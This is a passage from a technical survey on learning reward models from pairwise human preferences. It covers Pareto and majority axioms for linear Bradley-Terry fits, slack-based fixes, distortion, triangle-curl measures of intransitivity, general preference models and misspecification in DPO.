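Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c′ gets the lower reward. This also violates pairwise majority consistency, because θ = (1, 1) would reproduce the majority's ranking. With per-option values, the unanimous votes for c′ would raise its own reward. Here they can do so only by changing θ, which worsens the fit on the many disputed pairs. (The published proof shifts c in a direction that voters with the vector (1, 1) dislike. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, mention a correctable error in the proof, and the shift along (−1, 2) is one way to repair it.)

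The violation in the table is tiny, and it disappears if the shifts are ten times as large, because the unanimous votes then have more influence on θ. But it can be large if most votes compare other pairs. Suppose nearly all votes compare a, b and c, and c′ is at (−1, 2). Every voter then values c′ at 1 more than c, but the fitted reward of c′ is about 0.47 lower than that of c. The same could happen to a new response that nobody has compared.

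### Rules based on majorities

One possible remedy is to replace the votes on each pair with a single vote for the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already do this before fitting. Ge and colleagues prove that this step restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. But they also prove that no rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. In their proof, no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, so any rule must reverse the majority's choice on at least one pair. The rule's input does not show whether that majority was narrow or unanimous.

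A proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both axioms. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that some linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It also ensures that an option ranked first by a majority of voters comes first, and that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up.

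In the example with six options, this rule returns the majority's ranking regardless of the third voter's preferences, whereas the logistic fit is a compromise between the two groups.

The guarantee requires every voter's ranking to be linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule cannot fill even the first position if no linear reward agrees with all the unanimous preferences. The rule also requires solving a number of linear programs that can grow with the square of the number of options, up to about two million for 2,000 options.

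### Does a more flexible reward help?

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that a richer class of rewards, polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both axioms. Their counterexample uses two features, two voters who care only about the first feature, and one voter who cares only about the second. For degree D it has D(D + 1) + 2 options, so four are enough for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10.

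A linear reward fitted to several voters can contradict a preference they all share. In an example with three voters, two options are at (0, 0) and (δ, δ), where δ is very small, and the other two are at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75). The first two voters like the last two options best, and the third likes them least. The best-fitting reward is close to −x − y, where x and y are the two features, so it penalises both features although no voter dislikes either. It therefore ranks (0, 0) above (δ, δ), although all three voters prefer (δ, δ).

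Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two, and a suitable limit on the size of the weights. Their construction compares every pair of options and needs 27 options for width 2, 1,683 for width 10, and about 1.5 million for width 100. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

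These theorems show that for any fixed network, there is a data set large enough to make it fail. A network large enough to give the options in the data any combination of rewards has the same minimum loss as a model with a separate value for each option. With balanced comparisons, it then ranks those options by their Borda scores and respects unanimity among them. Even a linear reward can do this if the number of options is at most one more than the number of features and the features are in general position. A flexible network can therefore avoid the failure on the options in its training data, but this does not guarantee anything about new responses.

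Restrictions on training can also bring the problem back. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a case where θ can have length at most 1 and there is one voter, with vector (0.5, 1). The options are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter slightly prefers the third to the second. The best fit uses almost all of the allowed length on the first feature, because the first option differs much more from the others, and so it ranks the second option above the third. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that disagreement between voters has a similar effect, since it penalises large reward differences on disputed pairs.

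### Balanced feature differences

Changing the data can do more to preserve unanimous preferences than enlarging the model. Hollender and Kraiczy study linear rewards fitted to comparisons whose feature differences have equal length and cover all directions uniformly. They prove that if at least two voters have different reward directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs absent from the data. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses.

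For the logistic loss, there is a short explanation. If the winner leads by z, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)).

The last term is the same for z and −z, so it does not depend on who wins. With uniform directions, its average depends only on the length of θ. For a given length of θ, the average of the first term is lowest when θ points in the direction found by scaling each voter's parameter vector to length 1 and averaging the results. A feature difference that every voter likes has a positive inner product with each of these scaled vectors, and therefore with θ.

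In the example with voters (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), this average is about (0.14, 0.47), which correctly favours a shift along (−1, 2). The same calculation works for Gaussian feature differences with any covariance matrix, because θ is still a positively weighted sum of the voters' vectors. So an uneven spread of directions does not by itself cause violations. The counterexamples rely on more unusual arrangements, such as tight clusters of options.

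Dividing each feature difference by its length before fitting easily makes the lengths equal and does not change how linear voters choose. Uniform directions are harder to achieve, and it is an open question how many comparisons they would require in practice. Equal length also matters, because Hollender and Kraiczy found a case with two kinds of voter that violates Pareto optimality when directions are uniform but lengths are unequal.

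Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data, since θ would have to point exactly along (1, 1) in the example. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If voters are split between two directions, the axiom requires the reward to switch completely from one to the other when the second group's share passes 50%, whereas an average changes gradually.

### Individual slack

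Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data as they are and add an individual term, called slack, to each option's linear reward:

r(a) = θ · φ(a) + ε_a.

This model has the same form as the mixed model described earlier, but a linear program chooses the slack. The program minimizes the total |ε_a| while requiring the preferred option to lead by at least η on every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops some majority pairs, but never a unanimous one. Every entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could reduce the slack just by scaling up θ. The program always has a solution and makes no assumptions about the voters.

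For m options, the total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Setting θ to zero, which ignores the features, and spacing the slack terms η apart along the desired ranking achieves this bound. In the worst case, at least half this much slack is needed, because the options' features may be too similar to help. A margin η of order 1/m² keeps the total bounded as m grows, but only because the required reward differences shrink.

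New responses have no slack term, so their scores depend only on θ, which may still violate the axioms. A second program therefore adds a charge λ for each unit by which the linear part falls short of the margin on a pair. A larger λ allows more slack in exchange for a better θ, but the total never exceeds

(η + Δ√d) ⌊m²/4⌋,

where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two options in a constrained pair.

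Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data from a study of AI-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 questions and embeddings with 768 entries. The table shows how often θ alone reversed a preference.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
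| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with a charge for shortfalls | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The reported 16.12% reduction is a drop in percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. Most of the reduction comes from majority pairs. Ordinary fitting reversed only about one in 45 unanimous pairs, so it rarely violated Pareto optimality.

These rates were measured on the pairs that the programs used as constraints. Five hundred rankings of four statements give about 1,500 separate inequalities, roughly twice the number of features. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear model can often satisfy that many inequalities even when they are random. The low violation rates therefore do not show that θ would satisfy the preferences of new groups or rank new statements well. The comparison also favours the linear programs, because they are fitted directly to majority preferences, while the Bradley-Terry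 fit uses minority votes too.

### Representation and aggregation errors

A reward model can fail to match the pooled votes because its features miss relevant differences, or because no single reward fits the votes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these two sources exactly. Let p be the true share of voters who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same two embeddings. If q is the model's predicted probability, then

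excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q).

The first term, the embedding loss, is zero if every response has its own embedding. The second, the agreement cost, is zero only if some reward reproduces all the averaged probabilities and the model has found it. Cyclic preferences make this impossible, but so does the example with a, b and c, where every pair splits two to one.

More detailed embeddings reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because they reveal more disagreements that one reward cannot fit. In the paper's example, response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the embedding merges two of the responses, all the averaged probabilities are 1/2, and the whole loss is embedding loss. If it separates all three, the best reward still predicts 1/2 for every pair, and the same loss becomes agreement cost.

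A more detailed embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because the reward need not use the extra detail. But in experiments with jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, Dong, Yu and Poupart found that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The likely causes are limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward, rather than the features.

### Distortion

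Both axioms depend only on which option each voter prefers, not on how strongly. Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose by choosing without information about the strength of preferences. It is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang applied this idea to language-model training in 2025.

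Suppose 80% of voters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 20% value a at 0 and b at 10. Each voter follows the Bradley-Terry model with these values. The larger group chooses a 73% of the time and the smaller group almost always chooses b, so a wins about 58% of all votes and gets the higher fitted reward. But a's average utility is 0.8, compared with 2 for b, so the distortion is at least 2.5. If the smaller group valued b at 100 instead, the votes would hardly change, but the ratio would rise to 25.

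This loss occurs even without shared parameters, when each option has its own value and the number of votes is unlimited, because the logistic curve is nearly flat for strong preferences. With a single kind of voter, the fit would recover the true reward difference. Here the fit combines votes from two groups, and the votes are not labeled by group.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback, which uses pairwise preferences directly instead of a reward, achieves the best possible guarantee on average utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups of users.

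In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, training without a KL penalty produces only the first, as does Nash learning. Their alternative gives each response a probability related to the share of people who could have it as their first choice, which it infers from the pairwise votes. The exact shares cannot be recovered in general, because different populations can produce the same votes.

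## Preferences that the reward model cannot represent

More votes cannot correct a reward model's win probabilities if no set of scores gives the true probabilities, or if the model's features or architecture cannot represent scores that do.

### Ordered preferences that no scores fit

Preferences with a clear order can violate the Bradley-Terry model, as in the earlier example where voters split two to one on every pair. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, and b beats c 70% of the time. Both wins have odds of 7 to 3, and the model multiplies odds along a chain, so it predicts that a beats c with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. If a actually beats c only 70% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit predicts 64% for a against b and for b against c, and 76% for a against c.

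These fitted rewards still rank the options correctly, although the earlier Borda example shows that this is not guaranteed.

### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Let f(a, b) be the true log-odds that a beats b. For three responses to the same prompt, the curl is

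f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a).

If f is a difference of scores, the terms in the curl cancel, so the curl is zero. The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently for a random prompt. Wills and colleagues prove that I = 0 exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, apart from cases with probability zero.

To approximate f by score differences with the least mean squared error, score each response by its average log-odds against a random opponent. The remaining mean squared error is I/3. Since the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, an error of e in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most e²/8. The best unrestricted reward therefore has an expected loss at most I/24 higher than a predictor that uses the true probabilities.

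The table assumes that the three responses are equally likely and that each response in a pair or triple is drawn independently, so the same response can come up twice.

| a beats b | b beats c | a beats c | Curl | Excess loss of the best reward | I/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.0056 | 0.0066 |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 0.055 | 0.060 |

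The cycle in the last row costs about ten times as much as the ordered case.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6 if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Dong and colleagues use the curl to prove a lower bound on their agreement cost, but only for rewards whose predictions are never more extreme than the true probabilities. This condition excludes the best fit in the ordered example, which predicts 76% where the true probability is 70%.

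### Larger networks and more data

For ReLU networks with scores between −B and B, Wills and colleagues show that minimising the training loss on n comparisons gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ A + I/24 + 8𝓡 + 2M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here A is the network's approximation error, 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of its scores, and M = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison. A larger network reduces A, and more comparisons reduce the last two terms. Neither affects I/24, and the lower bound shows that the best achievable loss stays above zero when I is positive. The theorem is about DPO, but the argument applies to any model that predicts votes from score differences.

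With realistic amounts of data, the estimation terms can hide a moderate curl. For B = 5, δ = 0.05 and the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, the last term alone is 0.068, ten times the value of I/24 in the ordered example. Reducing the last term to that value would take about 17 million comparisons.

The effect on choices may also be smaller than the excess loss implies. Wills and colleagues bound the shortfall in predicting the preferred response by √(2 × excess loss), which is 10.6 percentage points in the ordered example. The actual shortfall is zero because the best reward puts the responses in the right order.

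### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues state the same condition in terms of wins. The Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences if and only if we can assign each option a positive number h so that, for every compared pair a and b, the ratio of a's wins to b's wins is h(a)/h(b). The reward for option a is then log h(a).

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions. Conversely, any preferences that follow the model could have come from such a process. They therefore regard strong dependence between the two responses as a warning sign, for example when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one.

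However, dependence doesn't prove that the model fails. In the earlier data set of 500 pairs that share no responses, each winner appears with only one loser, but separate values can match any win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The condition restricts the probabilities only when the compared pairs form loops.

When no reward fits the true probabilities exactly, training converges to the reward whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from them, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The choice of pairs therefore affects which reward the model learns as well as how precisely it is estimated. In the ordered example, if nearly all votes compare a with b or b with c, the model predicts that a beats c 84.5% of the time. If nearly all votes compare a with b or a with c, the model gives b and c equal rewards, although b beats c 70% of the time.

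Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no reward fitted them exactly but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With the original probabilities, the average error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

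### Departures in real preference data

Cycles are the easiest violations to look for. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests Llama 3 judges for the same inconsistency on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

Random votes can form cycles even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, so counts of cycles do not show that the model fails. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.845. One vote on each pair then forms a cycle 15% of the time.

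*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) allows for this noise. It tests strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each with probability at least one half, then a beats c with probability at least the larger of those two. Any model in which the win probability increases with a score difference has this property. The paper attributes it to all random utility models, but this is too broad because a population with several different rankings can have cyclic preferences. The test rejected the property for nearly all combinations of language model and data set. However, it would not detect the ordered example, where all three probabilities are 0.7, and it covers the preferences of language models, not people.

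There are good reasons to expect violations in human data too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that just three labelers can produce a cycle in the group's preferences, even when each has a consistent ranking. These arguments do not establish how large the violations are.

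We can hardly answer that question with ordinary reward-model data, because separate pairs contain no triangles and a labeler who ranks several responses at once cannot report a cycle. Estimating the curl requires repeated votes on all three pairs of a triple. In the ordered example, the squared curl is 0.72, and with 20 votes per pair, sampling noise adds about the same amount to the estimate. One could subtract the expected noise and average over many triples, but Wills and colleagues leave building such an estimator to future work.

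### Models that predict each pair directly

A general preference model predicts the log-odds f(a, b) for each pair, with the single requirement that f(b, a) = −f(a, b). A simple version gives each option two numbers, u and v, and sets

f(a, b) = u(a)v(b) − v(a)u(b).

If v is 1 for every option, this is the Bradley-Terry model with reward u. If v can vary, the model can fit the ordered example exactly by representing the options as vectors of equal length at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between two vectors, and 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, so all three pairs have the same log-odds. Angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees give a preference cycle.

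*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model on cycles built from UltraFeedback ratings. It compares each pair of responses in a cycle on a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, so that each response wins once. The test shows whether a model can represent cycles but doesn't measure how often they occur. An ordinary reward model could fit the same comparisons if the prompt named the criterion.

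*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a fourth response that beats every member of a three-response cycle, and reports that a two-dimensional general preference model fails to learn the cycle. Two dimensions cannot represent both patterns because the responses that a given vector beats all lie on one side of a line through the origin, while the members of a cycle surround the origin. The paper's own model combines an ordinary score with a cyclic part and reached higher accuracy. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) makes the same kind of separation and notes that cycles may be a real feature of the data rather than noise.

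The extra flexibility requires more comparisons. If every pair has its own probability, 1,000 options have 499,500 unknowns. Estimating each with a standard error of at most 0.05 can take 100 votes per pair, or about 50 million in total. Shared features can also reduce the number of unknowns here. Suppose f(a, b) = φ(a)ᵀWφ(b), where W is a matrix with Wᵀ = −W. Fitting W is logistic regression with d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, so 10 features give 45 unknowns, compared with 10 for a linear reward. With 500 comparisons of nearly even pairs, the typical error in the log-odds is 0.6, compared with 0.28 for the linear reward. An embedding of 4,096 numbers would give 8.4 million unknowns, unless we restrict W further.

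When preferences can't be represented by scores, a policy can't simply choose the highest-scoring response. Nash learning treats the choice as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If one response beats every other, this policy always picks it. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy has to randomise, and it can favour a different response from the one a score-based model ranks first. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time and c beats a 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced votes ranks a first, because a wins 65% of its comparisons on average. The Nash policy chooses c two-thirds of the time and a only one-sixth of the time.

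### Small errors in a linear reward

If a true reward exists but is only approximately linear, with an error of at most ε for every option, a number of queries proportional to d may not be enough to find an option within about ε of the best. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows a related difficulty for sequences of H decisions. Even when linear functions approximate the future rewards to within about √(H/d), a learner may need a number of trials that is exponential in H.

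In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) adapt the argument to bandits. They take k options whose feature vectors have length 1 and whose inner products with one another are at most ε in absolute value. One option has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Setting θ equal to the good option's feature vector gives that option's reward exactly and is off by at most ε for the others. But a query that returns 0 rules out only the option queried, so a learner needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average in the worst case, even without noise.

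Such a set of k options exists whenever the number of features d is at least 8 log k / ε². With 4,096 features and an error of ε = 0.2, k can be about 780 million. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees only 167 options. Votes would not make the search much easier, since a duel between two options gives no more information than querying both exactly.

If the learner accepts a larger loss, the number of queries no longer has to depend on k. A learner that queries about 4d log log d + 16 options, chosen by a nearly optimal design, can estimate every reward to within ε(1 + √(2d)). The factor √(2d) comes from coverage, as with voting noise, but these errors are systematic and do not average out. For 10 features and ε = 0.01, about 49 queries suffice, and the chosen option is at most 0.11 worse than the best. For 4,096 features and the same ε, the bound on this loss is 1.8, which guarantees nothing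 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With noisy rewards, k options and T rounds, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(dT log(kT)) + εT√d log T.

The second term grows at least in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret no longer tends to zero. They show that this growth is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when k is comparable to T.

As with the ReLU neuron, prediction is much easier than finding the best option. If test options come from the same distribution as the training options, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², and the approximation term ε² is not multiplied by d.

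*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the features in these examples approximate the rewards well but are uninformative. Du and colleagues reply, in effect, that their construction includes a hard case for almost all feature extractors. The two points are compatible because the hard case also requires an unlucky reward. If a text embedding places good responses near one another, querying some of them provides evidence about the rest.

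### Restricted policies in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the rewards come from the language model's own probabilities, so limits on the policies the model can represent also limit the rewards it can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that these limits can make the policy worse than it was before training.

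Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and it gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so no θ reproduces the true rewards. The table uses β = 1 and unlimited votes.

| Training | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Average true reward |
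|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all votes on a and c | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all votes on a and b | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| KL-penalised training on the true rewards | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

Votes between a and c increase θ because a is better than c. Increasing θ also lowers the probability of b, the best response. Poor coverage by the starting policy and incomplete optimisation do not cause this failure.

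*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When the true reward is not linear, its bound for training with a separate linear reward model contains a constant error that more data cannot remove, whereas adjusting β can control the corresponding error for DPO. This paper restricts the reward model to be linear and assumes that the policy class contains the best penalised policy, while Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy and assume that the separate reward model is accurate.

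Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free correction to the implied reward of each training response. A penalty keeps these corrections in directions that would not change the outcome of KL-penalised training when β is large. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the corrections supply. The result no longer depends on which pairs received most of the votes.

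Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Training on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on part of MMLU-Pro, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. When a smaller Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had to rank correct MMLU-Pro answers above wrong ones, another variant of DPO, called IPO, improved accuracy more than AuxDPO did. AuxDPO also adds two trainable numbers for every comparison, so these results do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.
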